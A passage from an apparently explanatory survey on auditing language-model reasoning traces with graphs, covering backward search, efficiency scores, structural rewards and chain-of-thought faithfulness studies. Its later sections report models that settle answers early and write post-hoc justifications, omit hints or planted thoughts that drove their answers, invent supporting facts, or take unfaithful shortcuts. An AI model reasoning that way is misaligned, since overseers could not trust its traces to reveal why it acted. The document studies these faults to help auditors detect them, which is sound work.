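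Foutter and colleagues prove that a mechanistically faithful model always writes consistent traces, which would make any inconsistency a sign of unfaithfulness. The proof assumes that the text affects the car in line with its meaning. If a car sped up whenever its model wrote "slow down", the text would still control the speed, but the text and the action would be inconsistent. Their definition also requires the images to affect the path only through the text. That seems too strict for driving, since "keep lane" doesn't describe the shape of the next bend.

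They then trained a small model, Pinocchio, to judge the five pairs, and used its judgments as a reward when training a driving model. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, all five pairs were consistent in 61.4% of the driving model's runs, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths. The model trained with Pinocchio produced slightly less accurate paths. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both labeled Pinocchio's training data and judged consistency in this test, so some of the gain may be agreement with Gemini. However, Gemini's judgments matched the majority of four human annotators in 87–95% of cases, depending on the pair.

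The researchers also report that the trained model was 1.6 times as responsive to rare hazards as an existing driving model. They tested both on 66 scenes with hazards such as a falling cyclist painted in. The trained model responded properly in only about five scenes (7.6%) and the existing model in about three (4.6%), which is too few to show much.

There are some direct tests of the mechanistic kind. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced a driving model's trace with one that didn't fit the scene, and its F1 score on navigation decisions fell from 72.1% to 11.8%. When they kept the model's own trace and only flipped direction words at random, the score fell to 16.8%. The text clearly affected the decision, but the direction words state the decision, and a model could copy them without using the reasoning that comes before. The text had much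 less influence on a second task, drawing a path to a target, where the mismatched trace raised the average error only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres.

Lin and colleagues trained another version to decide first and explain afterwards. It scored 74.5% on the navigation decisions, a little better than the version that reasoned first.

Reasoning text also had a large but incomplete effect on a simulated robot arm. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) gave the arm a wrong instruction along with the reasoning text for the right one. The text recovered 47.8 percentage points of lost success, but the success rate was still 38.0 points below normal. Such tests also need a control for the mere presence of text. In *Why2Speak* (2026), rewarding a model for depending on its trace did not measurably improve faithfulness. One explanation is that a model can come to need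 some text before it acts, regardless of the text's content.

### Records of an agent's commitments

When an agent sends a boat or saves something to its memory, an investigator may later want to know what evidence it had at the time. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a standard record for this, and an agent may make no lasting change without one. The record holds a claim, the type of claim, its premises and evidence, the tests the claim failed, the evidence that is missing, and a verdict. Nobody edits a record afterwards. New evidence leads to a new version that links to the old one, and the program that acts on a record adds what it did.

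Their example is a flood rescue. A forecast gives a boat a 0.92 chance of getting through the northern channel, but conditions differ from those in which the forecasting model is reliable. The verdict is therefore to defer, and a current view of the channel is marked as missing in the record. A drone then finds debris in the channel. A second version of the record rejects the route, the first version stays on file, and a separate record clears a longer southern route. This handles expired statements much as McCarthy's situations did, since each version belongs to a moment.

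The numbers in the example are invented, and Chang and Chang haven't yet tested whether such records improve an agent's decisions. They also point out that the automatic tests check only what the record contains. A model that made up the drone's report could fill in every field correctly and pass the tests.

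## Which steps does the final answer rest on?

After checking a long trace, an auditor usually has a list of bad steps, some of which may have nothing to do with the answer. A program can sort them by searching backwards along the premise links. It marks the final answer, then the answer's premises, then their premises, and so on until there is nothing new to mark. The marked steps are called answer-reaching because a path of premise links leads from each of them to the answer. The rest are called off-path.

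Suppose the model makes a false start on the pen problem by working out what the first ten pens brought in:

```
(1) 3 boxes                              given
(2) 12 pens in each box                  given
(3) 10 pens sold                         given
(4) the rest sell at $2 each             given
(5) 36 pens                              from 1 and 2
(6) the ten pens sold brought in $20     from 3 and 4
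(7) 26 left                              from 5 and 3
(8) $52                                  from 7 and 4
```

Statement (6) is wrong, because the question gives a price only for the pens that are left. The search starts at (8) and marks (7) and (4). From (7) it marks (5) and (3), and from (5) it marks (1) and (2). No marked statement cites (6), so (6) is off-path. The written argument for $52 doesn't depend on (6), though (6) may still have influenced the model. Since premises always come before their conclusions, the program needs only one pass from the end of the trace to the beginning.

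In a graph with several types of link, such as ReasoningFlow's, the search should follow only the links from premises to conclusions. In the earlier trace, where the model corrected 38 pens to 36, a search that followed every link would pass through the model's plan to check its multiplication and wrongly count the 38 as part of the basis for the $52.

A step can be useful even if it isn't on the path to the final answer. For example, if the model ended by checking that 26 + 10 = 36, no later step would cite the check, so the search wouldn't mark it.

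### Errors that never reach the answer

Lee and colleagues used their graphs to find out where errors lead in the mathematics and science traces of three reasoning models. On average, 79.6% of the erroneous steps never connected to the final answer, 6.0% connected to a right answer, and 14.4% led to a wrong one. The results for each model and task were:

| Model and task | Errors | No connection | Right answer | Wrong answer |
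|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, mathematics | 123 | 80% | 10% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1, mathematics | 215 | 89% | 4% | 7% |
| GPT-oss-120B, mathematics | 61 | 64% | 3% | 33% |
| QwQ-32B, science | 3,398 | 83% | 6% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1, science | 2,928 | 86% | 5% | 8% |
| GPT-oss-120B, science | 1,409 | 75% | 8% | 17% |

The headline figures are close to a plain average of these six rows, which gives each row equal weight even though the mathematics rows contain only 399 errors between them. Pooling all 8,134 errors gives 83%, 6% and 11%, so the weighting makes little difference. The results can vary much more with the kind of model. Qwen2.5-32B, which has no training in long reasoning, made 83 errors on the mathematics problems, and 63% of them led to a wrong answer.

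An overlooked link can make an error appear off-path when it isn't. Lee and colleagues read 30 of the off-path errors and found that three appeared off-path because of a missing link. Of the rest, the model had switched to a different approach in 12, corrected the step in 10, and rejected the underlying assumption in three. In the last two, the step was an irrelevant fact. This is reassuring, but with only 30 cases, the true share of missing links could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%.

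They also had GPT-5.1 redraw the graphs of DeepSeek-R1's mathematics traces. The share of errors off the path to the final answer hardly changed (89.7%, against 89.3% with Gemini), but the share leading to a wrong answer fell from 7.0% to 1.1%. The finding that the final answer doesn't rest on most errors looks fairly solid, but how the remaining errors are classified depends heavily on which model draws the graphs.

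This is a problem for audits that reject any trace containing an error, as Ling and colleagues did before taking a vote. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) explains that such a rule assumes a sequence of steps with no corrections, where every step after a mistake inherits it and the final answer is wrong. It also notes that this assumption fails once a model can go back and correct itself. In the table, QwQ-32B made about 17 errors per trace on the 198 science questions, and DeepSeek-R1 about 15. Unless a few traces contain most of these errors, the rule would reject nearly every trace, including many with right answers.

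Errors on a path to the answer are a better place to start. Someone who only needs the answer can probably ignore the others. The 6.0% that connect to a right answer still matter to anyone auditing the reasoning. Lee and colleagues suspect that the multiple-choice format of the science questions explains some of them, since a model can get a molecule's structure slightly wrong and still pick the right option.

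Some errors are much more dangerous than the averages suggest. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, on logic grids, arithmetic puzzles and planning problems. They redrew each trace as a tree whose nodes hold the state of the solution so far, such as a half-filled grid. They then tested every step with programs that encoded the rules and computed which states still allowed a solution. When a trace contained a result that its established state didn't permit, its odds of ending in a wrong answer were 2.9 times those of a trace without one, for the same task and trace length. The model's own checks seldom caught such steps, and the final answers relied on them.

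This is consistent with ReasoningFlow, because most errors can be off the path to the final answer even if a trace with an error is more likely to end in a wrong answer. The tasks also differ. A wrong entry in a grid stays there until the model removes it, and every action in a plan is part of the answer, so an auditor has less reason to expect errors in problems like these to be harmless.

A large amount of abandoned work is also a warning sign. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet draw a graph of each trace and colour the abandoned attempts. Their Failed-Step Fraction is the share of nodes that are abandoned. In the pen example, one of the four derived statements belongs to an abandoned attempt, so the fraction is 25% if we leave out the given facts.

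The study compared 16 traces per question from each of ten reasoning models, so that differences in question difficulty alone couldn't explain the results. In both mathematics and science, traces with a lower fraction of steps in failed branches were more often right for every model. This fraction predicted correctness more consistently than the length of the trace or the share of text reviewing earlier work. Picking the trace with the lowest fraction out of 64 raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by up to 10%. Deleting failed branches from wrong traces also improved accuracy, which suggests that off-path text can affect what a model writes next.

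### Solutions with no loose ends

We might expect a model to leave the dead ends of its search out of the solution it shows the user. *DAG-Math* tests this with a property that Zhang and colleagues call logical closeness. A solution is logically closed if every node except the final answer has at least one outgoing link, which means the model uses everything it derives. If the answer is also correct, they call the solution perfect reasoning.

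A graph is closed exactly when the backward search marks every node. In a closed graph, only the answer has no outgoing link. Since the graph is finite and has no loops, following outgoing links from any node must eventually lead to the answer. In the pen example, (6) has no outgoing link, so the solution isn't closed even though its answer, $52, is right.

In their own example, the problem is to count the integers k from −300 to 300 for which 2 log(x − 1) = log k has exactly one real solution. Squaring gives (x − 1)² = k, so x = 1 ± √k. Only 1 + √k is allowed, because x must be greater than 1, so each of the 300 positive values of k gives exactly one solution and the answer is 300. One written solution first states that the equation has two solutions for any k, then corrects this to one and answers 300. No later step uses the wrong statement, so the graph isn't closed.

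Zhang and colleagues sampled 32 solutions per problem from five models, all from 2025, on three sets of competition problems. They found that the share of right answers varied widely from model to model, while the share that was both right and closed varied much less. These are the results for two Gemini models on AIME 2025:

| Model | Right answer | Right and closed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.4% | 17.0% |
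| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking first | 64.0% | 35.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 37.4% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, thinking first | 49.2% | 24.5% |

They conclude that models reach many of their right answers by searching among possibilities, and that this search raises accuracy without a matching gain in strict derivation. In a toy example, two separate chains of statements start from the same point, and one of them ends in the right answer. If the model extends either chain with equal probability at every step, it gets the right answer half the time. But it writes a closed solution with the right answer only if it never touches the wrong chain. If each chain has L nodes, counting the shared start, the chance of this is (1/2)^(L−1), or about 3% when L is 6.

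A solution fails this measure if it includes a final check that no other step cites, or a correct remark that turns out to be unnecessary. Neither suggests that the model found its answer by luck, so the interpretation goes somewhat further than the measure supports. The models that thought before answering wrote more closed solutions, perhaps partly because they had already made their false starts in the hidden reasoning trace.

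Closeness also doesn't test whether the steps are valid. In the earlier slip, the model writes 38 pens, then 26 left, then $52. Every statement leads to the next and the answer is right, so this would count as perfect reasoning by this measure, but an auditor would still need to check each step.

### Measuring how focused a trace is

Closeness is too strict for a raw reasoning trace, where some exploration is normal. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how concentrated the reasoning is. Its benchmark has 21 kinds of grid-based logic puzzle, including Sudoku. GPT-5.2 splits each trace into single claims, such as "this cell contains a 9", and the puzzle program checks them against the clues and the solution.

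GPT-5-mini identifies the links, and no program checks them. For each claim, it reads the trace up to that point and either names a rule and the earlier claims it uses, or treats the claim as simply stated. No program checks claims whose truth changes as the grid fills up either, such as that column 5 already contains a 4.

A backward search from the claims that make up the solution finds everything that supports them. Berdoz and colleagues collect the checking in a separate set, which contains whatever the model derives from the solution claims and the extra premises it needs for that. They then define an efficiency score for the whole graph, based on an imaginary flow:

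1. One unit of flow starts at the claims with no incoming links, divided equally among them.
2. At each claim, the flow divides equally among the outgoing links. Flow that reaches a claim with no outgoing link leaves the graph.
3. The total flow through a claim v is m(v), and its share of the total over all claims is p(v) = m(v) / Σm.

This is a Markov chain, a process in which the next move depends only on the current position. The entropy of the shares measures how evenly the flow is spread:

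H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

If every claim has the same share, H reaches its maximum of ln|V|, where |V| is the number of claims. The efficiency η is

η = (ln|V| − H) / (ln|V| − ln|C*|)

where |C*| is the smallest number of claims that states the whole solution. For the pen problem that number is 1, so ln|C*| is 0. Here is the calculation with and without the dead end:

| | Without (6) | With (6) |
|---|---|---|
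| Each of the four given facts | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (5) 36 pens | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (6) the ten pens sold brought in $20 | – | 0.25 |
| (7) 26 left | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| (8) $52 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Total flow | 3.25 | 3.125 |
| Entropy H | 1.778 | 1.968 |
| ln\|V\| | 1.946 | 2.079 |
| Efficiency η | 0.086 | 0.054 |

The dead end draws flow away from (7) and (8), and the score falls by more than a third, as intended. But the measure also gives a low score to a single straight chain, where each claim has one premise and one use. All the flow passes through every claim, so the shares are equal, H is ln|V|, and the efficiency is 0, although the model wasted nothing. A high score therefore indicates that the flow converges on a few claims, not necessarily that the reasoning has no detours.

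The main analysis of the graphs covers only one of the benchmark's 21 puzzles, Tents, in which the solver places tents next to trees to match a count for each row and column. The analysis uses 85 solved traces on grids from 4 × 4 to 7 × 7: 35 from Kimi K2, 30 from Qwen3 235B and 20 from DeepSeek V3.2.

Efficiency was uncorrelated with the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the trace (r = −0.05) and moderately correlated with the share of checked claims that were correct (r = 0.33). Berdoz and colleagues conclude that length is a poor guide to the quality of reasoning. Longer traces tended to contain more checking relative to the reasoning behind the solution (r = 0.53).

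The near-zero correlation between efficiency and length comes partly from combining the models. It was about −0.40 within DeepSeek V3.2 and within Qwen3, so their longer traces tended to be less efficient, but it was 0.18 within Kimi K2. Correctness correlates more strongly with the share of claims that the backward search marks (r = 0.58) than with efficiency. That share may be the better choice for an auditor who wants one number, and it is much easier to explain.

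Failed traces were also less efficient. Ten failed Tents traces had an average efficiency of 0.055, compared with 0.127 for 35 solved ones of similar size, and contained about 50% more claims. Ten failed traces are too few to say much about other puzzles.

### Choosing and rewarding traces by their structure

If a trace's structure is related to its quality, it might help to choose between traces or to train models. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a scoring model for both purposes in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*. A language model chooses the parents of each step, and a program merges unbranched runs of steps into larger nodes. DeepSeek-V3.2 then compares two traces for the same question. It judges the overall organisation using a summary of every node, and the individual steps using only the main path from the start to the final answer.

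All the traces in these comparisons had right answers, so the preferences concern the reasoning alone. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 103,000 such pairs to score traces. When the model chose the best of 16 traces by Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 44.7% to 64.0%. This large gain supports the idea that well-organised traces are more often right.

In a further test to help gauge what the graph contributed, DeepSeek-V3.2 also compared 1,497 pairs of plain traces without it. It reached no verdict in 232 cases, but agreed with the graph-based verdict in 93% of the others. The graph seems to have helped mainly with close calls.

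For training, the researchers combined the score with a check of the answer:

reward = c × (0.8 + 0.2 × s)

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s is the score, mapped to a value between 0 and 1. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0 even if its trace is tidy, and a right answer gets between 0.8 and 1. Across three small models, this reward raised average benchmark scores by about 2 to 4 percentage points over rewarding right answers alone.

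Other methods from 2026 build the backward search into the reward more directly. *Graph Reasoning Paradigm* (2026) rewards a model for writing a graph with a path to the final answer and few disconnected parts, and adds a reward based on a search back from the known answer. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) uses the model's attention, the mechanism through which it draws on earlier text, to link tokens, and filters out those with no route to the answer. *SARL* (2026) rewards the shape of the reasoning without using reference answers, so it also works on open-ended tasks. These rewards for shape don't by themselves show that a step is valid, and a model could create a path by citing a step it didn't need.

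### What a wrong link does to a path

The backward search depends on the extractor getting every link right. Suppose the extractor misses the link from (5) to (7) in the pen example. The search then stops at (7) on that side, and the 36 pens, the number of boxes and the number of pens per box all become off-path. If the model had written 38 pens, the audit would classify the error as harmless. A false link from (6) to (8) would instead put the $20 among the grounds for the answer and make a harmless mistake look serious.

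Berdoz and colleagues checked 200 of their extracted rule applications by hand, each consisting of a claim and the premises behind it. They found 151 fully correct, or 75.5%. Most of the others lacked a premise. If errors were independent, the chance that several in a row are all correct would fall quickly:

| Rule applications in a row | Chance that all are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75.5% |
| 2 | 57% |
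| 5 | 25% |
| 10 | 6% |

So a path of five would be entirely right only about a quarter of the time. This estimate is rough and may be too low. Errors probably cluster in confusing passages, which would leave more paths intact than the table suggests. A rule application also counts as wrong if the extractor missed just one of its premises, even if the path runs through a premise it found. Even so, a long path from an early error to the answer is weak evidence that the answer rests on that error until someone has read the steps in between.

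Whole-graph measures are less sensitive to errors in the graph. Berdoz and colleagues removed single claims or links at random, or added up to four links, and recalculated the efficiency score. On 6 × 6 and 7 × 7 grids, one change typically shifted the score by about 5% or less. On 4 × 4 grids, adding one link shifted it by 16.5%, and adding four shifted it by 34%. One wrong link matters less in a large graph because most of the flow goes through other links.

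These tests involve fewer errors than the hand check suggests a graph contains. The 35 solved traces in the comparison with failed ones had 168 claims on average. If even half of those claims came from rule applications, and a quarter of the applications were faulty, each graph would contain about 20 faulty ones, compared with the four links added in the test. Efficiency also depends on the choice of extractor. Berdoz and colleagues report a 1.9% variation in efficiency across six extractors, but their published averages for Qwen3's traces range from 0.15 to 0.29.

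The efficiency score is therefore safer for comparing groups of traces processed by the same extractor than for judging a single trace. To decide whether a particular error affected the answer, an auditor should read the text of the steps on the path between them. If the search finds no path, it helps to read the steps just after the error, in case one of them uses the error but the graph is missing the link.

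## If every step follows, is that how the model reached its answer?

When a model solves the pen problem correctly, a backward search from the $52 finds every statement the written argument depends on. Suppose the user had added, "I think the answer is $52." The model could copy that figure and still write the same seven statements with the same links. Every step would follow from true premises, and the solution would pass the audit. If the auditor added the user's remark to the graph as a given fact, no link would lead from it to another statement, so the search would class it as off-path even though the answer came from it.

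A graph can't rule out that the model reached its answer another way, because it contains only what the model wrote, and a true conclusion usually has many valid derivations. The $52 also follows if we price all 36 pens at $2 and subtract $20 for the ten that the shop sold, or if we count the remaining pens as two full boxes and two loose ones. A model that already has the answer, from whatever source, can write any of these derivations.

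Researchers call reasoning post hoc when the model settles on its answer before it writes the trace. Such reasoning can still be correct. For example, a person who sees at a glance that the answer is $52 can write out a correct derivation afterwards.

### Steering a model to a wrong answer

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) looked for early answers inside five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. Every question had two possible answers. The models had to decide whether a sentence about sport was plausible, whether a description contained an anachronism, whether an action was socially acceptable, or whether a statement followed from a few facts about an ordering.

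The researchers recorded each model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes text, just before the trace began. They averaged these over the questions that the model went on to answer with "yes", did the same for "no", and took the difference:

w = average before "yes" − average before "no"

The direction w predicted the answers to new questions with an AUC above 0.9 in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and task for sport, anachronisms and social questions. AUC is the chance that a random "yes" case ranks above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was only 0.69 to 0.88 on the logic questions, where writing out the steps generally helped most.

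They then took questions that a model had answered correctly and had it answer again. While it wrote, they added a multiple of w to its activations to push it towards the wrong answer, a technique known as steering. This changed more answers than an equally large push in a random direction. GPT-5-mini sorted the resulting traces by whether all the premises were true and whether the answer followed from them. A random sample of 200 came out like this:

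| Class | All premises true? | Answer follows? | Traces | Check that could find the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | yes | yes | 5 | none |
| Non-entailment | yes | no | 40 | links |
| Confabulation | no | yes | 47 | facts |
| Hallucination | no | no | 108 | links or facts |

In one case of non-entailment, a model correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest. In one case of confabulation, a model judging a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi wrote that he is a basketball player and inferred the wrong answer from that. A perfect check of the links would flag 148 of the 200 traces and pass the other 52. Checking the facts as well would catch the 47 confabulations.

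A graph might catch some of those 47 by checking its links alone. One trace labelled as confabulation contains the step "Mel finished above Ada, which means Ada finished above Mel". The classification counts this as a false premise because it divides a trace only into premises and a final answer. A graph would have a separate node for each half of that sentence, and the second half doesn't follow from the first.

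The proportions are a poor guide to ordinary use because stronger steering produced more hallucinations and the sample mixes all steering strengths. GPT-5-mini also had the right answer to each question, which an auditor often won't have. When it judged the sample again, it gave 81.5% of the traces the same label.

The judge must have mislabelled the five traces it called sound, since a sound argument can't have a false conclusion. The case that should worry an auditor most is a sound argument for a right answer that the model reached in some other way. The researchers couldn't produce this case because they only pushed models towards wrong answers.

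It is also unclear how much the written reasoning affected the model's answers. In the lime example, the answer changed although the premises stayed correct, which suggests that something other than the text determined it. But the steering continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have directly pushed the model into picking the wrong option. In the Messi example, the model may have fitted a premise to an answer it had already settled on. Or steering may have led it to write a false premise and then reason normally from it, in which case the trace is faithful but wrong. Cox and colleagues point out that the false premises fit the wrong answers closely. That makes a general breakdown of reasoning unlikely, but it is consistent with either explanation.

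A simpler test supports the idea that the models reached many of these answers early. Replacing the trace with three dots changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The early answers could still change, though, since swapping in a misleading trace changed 52–78% of answers on the anachronism questions.

None of these five models had training in long reasoning. When Cox and colleagues tried the method on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B, steering had barely more effect than a random push. They suggest that such a model works out its answer mostly in the trace. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, got a different result when they studied whether reasoning models call an external tool. They could often predict the decision before the trace began, and steering reversed it in 7–79% of cases, depending on the model and the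 benchmark. The trace then often justified the new decision. Choosing whether to call a tool may take much less computation than solving a problem, which could explain part of the difference.

### Faults that a graph can show

Models also write traces like these without any steering. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) gave models documents containing false claims and examined 2,763 responses that went along with them. Llama 4 Maverick claimed to know the false fact independently in 15.2% of its responses, or about 9% after a correction. In one, it wrote that it had found a village called The Hague in Douglas County, Nebraska. In a graph, that village would be a premise with no source, since no link would run to it from the question or from anything the model had established. An auditor could then check whether the village exists.

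In another response from the same study, a Gemini model concluded that the document was wrong but still gave the document's answer. A graph would show that the answer contradicts its premises.

A graph can also reveal an unsupported leap. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem from the Putnam, an American university mathematics competition, which asks for which n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single set of numbers for n = 2, which didn't work. It then wrote that after a "careful examination of the constraints" it had found no solutions for any n of 2 or more. Its answer, n = 1, is right, but its only support for ruling out every larger n is one failed example, so a check of that link should fail.

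The researchers call this an unfaithful illogical shortcut. They searched for more in six models' correct solutions to 215 Putnam problems, and found them less often in reasoning models than in other models from the same companies. When the researchers generated new solutions to problems with confirmed shortcuts, 65% contained one again, compared with a baseline of 18.8%, so the shortcuts weren't random. The stronger models also classed their own shortcuts as illogical when asked about them in a separate conversation.

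A fault in a trace doesn't prove that the trace is unfaithful, because the model may really have reasoned that way. The evidence of unfaithfulness is stronger when a faulty step is followed by a right answer, as when the model writes 38 pens but still concludes that 26 are left, because following the written steps would have led to a different answer. Even then, a lucky guess or a second error could also explain the right answer.

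Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that traces are more useful for discounting an unreliable output than for certifying a good one, and the same is true of graphs. An auditor who finds a step that doesn't follow has a reason to distrust the argument, whatever produced it, but finding no fault shows only that the argument works.

### Influences that leave no mark

Researchers can turn the user's remark about the $52 into an experiment. They add a hint to a question, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the trace mentions the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes an early version from 2023, in which Turpin and colleagues used a pattern as the hint. They reordered the options in the prompt's multiple-choice examples so that the correct choice always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter for the new question too, and their accuracy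 fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations justified the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, published the same year, Lanham, Chen and colleagues changed the trace but not the question. They cut off a 175-billion-parameter model's traces after each sentence and asked for the answer. The full trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% on three sets of school science questions.

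The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's traces. One problem asks what share of a population owns at least four televisions, when 30% own at least one and 24% of those own four or more. After the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the trace, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. The model was evidently using the trace on this problem, but it mostly didn't need to on the science questions. The models and traces were very different from today's (the average trace had four sentences), though later experiments have also found that dependence on the trace varies with the task.

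*Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, published by Anthropic in 2025, extended the hint test to reasoning models, comparing each model's answers with and without a hint. The newsletter article *Reasoning for No Reason* gives examples of the six kinds of hint used. In one, the model read that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. In another, it read that it had gained unauthorised access to the system, and was then given the answer. When the models used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of traces on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

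If a hint leads a model to a wrong answer, the trace must contain a false premise or a step that doesn't follow, because a sound argument can't have a false conclusion. A good enough audit will detect that fault, though it won't reveal the hint that caused it. If the hint points to the right answer, the trace may contain no fault to detect.

Richards, Sanz-Cruzado Puig and Mccreadie tested this case in *Correct but Incomplete* (2026). They asked six open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, questions about science, arithmetic and general facts. They then asked each question again with the correct answer added as the user's guess. For each model, they took 30 questions where its answer changed from wrong to right, and the first author read all 180 traces.

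Depending on the model, 90–100% of the traces didn't mention the guess, and 36–59% of those still gave a logically valid derivation of the answer. The published percentages imply that 173 of the 180 traces left out the guess and that 87 of those were valid. About half of the traces that left out the guess could therefore pass a check of every step, even though the guess was the only difference between the two prompts.

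That is close to the pen example, but the figure assumes that the guess caused each change. The study compared prompts with and without the guess but didn't test an irrelevant remark in the same place, and any rewording can change some answers. Without the guess, all six models also scored below 50% on the yes-or-no questions, which is worse than chance, and two scored 10% and 17%. Many of the original answers may therefore have failed because of something other than bad reasoning, such as an unreadable format. Where the guess did matter, it may have led the model to find and use a correct derivation. Richards and colleagues say their results show that valid but incomplete traces exist, but not how common they are on ordinary questions.

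### The same question in reverse

Ordinary questions contain no planted hint, so we can't check whether the trace mentions one. Arcuschin and colleagues instead asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?" They used 4,834 pairs in which exactly one of the two answers should be "yes", and asked each question ten times.

One pair of questions compares the Ajay River in India with a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no, giving the reason that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it usually answered no again, but now gave the reason that places on different continents are not south of one another in any practical sense.

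The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the error matched the model's general leaning towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that type. By this measure, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget. Earlier versions of the study reported rates of 3.2–19.6%, which fell when the researchers removed ambiguous questions.

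These figures are low for the better models, which have all since been replaced by newer ones. The cause is also uncertain. The order of the names may affect which facts a model recalls, and the model may then reason normally from those facts. But in a median of 18% of unfaithful pairs, the model cited consistent facts and changed only its line of argument, which a difference in recall can't explain.

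A graph of the second Gemini trace should fail a careful check, because being on another continent doesn't prevent a place from being further south. Only a comparison of the two graphs would show that the model used the hemispheres as a premise when they supported "no" and dropped them when they supported "yes". An auditor who suspects a bias can get this evidence without access to the model's internals, but only for questions with a natural reverse.

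### How much does an omission matter?

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a 2025 position paper by 16 researchers, sets three conditions for a faithful trace:

- The reasoning is sound by the standards of its subject.
- The stated reasons are causally relevant. If someone could replace a statement with its opposite and still get the same answer, the statement fails this condition.
- The trace is complete, in that it discloses all the relevant causes of the conclusion.

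A graph audit tests only whether the argument is sound. The paper's standard is also stricter than faithfulness as used so far, since a bad argument would fail it even if it described the model's reasoning exactly. The paper warns that people rely on traces that nobody has tested in this way. Of 1,000 sampled papers that used chain of thought, it counted 244 that presented the trace as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medicine.

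The blogger nostalgebraist argued the other side in 2024, in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*. Most experiments, nostalgebraist points out, test whether the answer depends on the trace alone, not whether the trace correctly describes the model's reasoning. On an easy question, the model may work out the answer first, then describe that reasoning and state the result. The description could be accurate even though changing it wouldn't change the answer.

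As an analogy, the essay imagines a machine that takes over a person's voice. The machine makes the person say that Paris is in France and that everyone in France speaks Italian, then returns control just before the person names the language most spoken in Paris. Answering "French" contradicts the earlier words, so it would count as unfaithful in experiments that insert mistakes into a model's trace. But "French" is the true answer, and the person never chose the earlier words. This is a fair objection to reading too much into those experiments. It applies less to the hint experiments, where the model writes the whole trace itself.

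Another of the essay's points does concern hints. No explanation lists every influence on a decision, and we don't expect people's explanations to. That is true, but some omissions matter more than others. We might not mind if a doctor's report left out that the doctor was tired, but we would mind if it left out that the doctor had copied the diagnosis from a colleague. Leaving out a user's remark that supplies the $52 is more like leaving out the copying. The position paper doesn't ask for a full list either, and it accepts that a trace may be useful without matching the internal computation one to one, so the two disagree less than their titles suggest.

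Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, tested whether a trace that doesn't mention a hint can still affect the answer. In their main experiments with three small models, at least 80% of the traces behind hinted answers did not mention the hint. They then replaced these traces with three dots. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, and in one setting it changed in 60%, so the text had affected the answer in those cases.

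They also generated many traces per question, on the theory that a short explanation may leave out a hint that a fuller one would include. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B. That sounds better than it is. If each trace has probability p of mentioning the hint, and the traces are independent, the chance for k traces is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

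With p = 0.13 and k = 16, this already gives 0.89. An auditor can use the method by generating more traces and looking for influences that appear in only some of them, but a high score is weak evidence about any single trace. The figure stayed below 50% for the other two models, and extra traces hardly helped when the hint was metadata or a visual marker.

A further analysis in the same paper found that part of a hint's effect can pass through a trace that never mentions the hint. The hint changes what the model writes, and that text then changes the answer. So the links in the graph may correspond to something real, but the graph doesn't show why the model took this line of argument. Creswell and Shanahan's system has the same gap, since its traces don't record why the selection model chose certain facts.

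Text in a trace can affect what follows. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers planted thoughts such as "I should avoid Lincoln" in the traces of reasoning models. When the thoughts had an extreme motive, DeepSeek-R1 included the item to be avoided in 26.4% of its answers, down from 99.7%. Yet the model disclosed the planted thought as a reason in only 5.1% of cases. An auditor should therefore draw the graph from the trace, not from the model's later explanation.

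### When a model needs the trace

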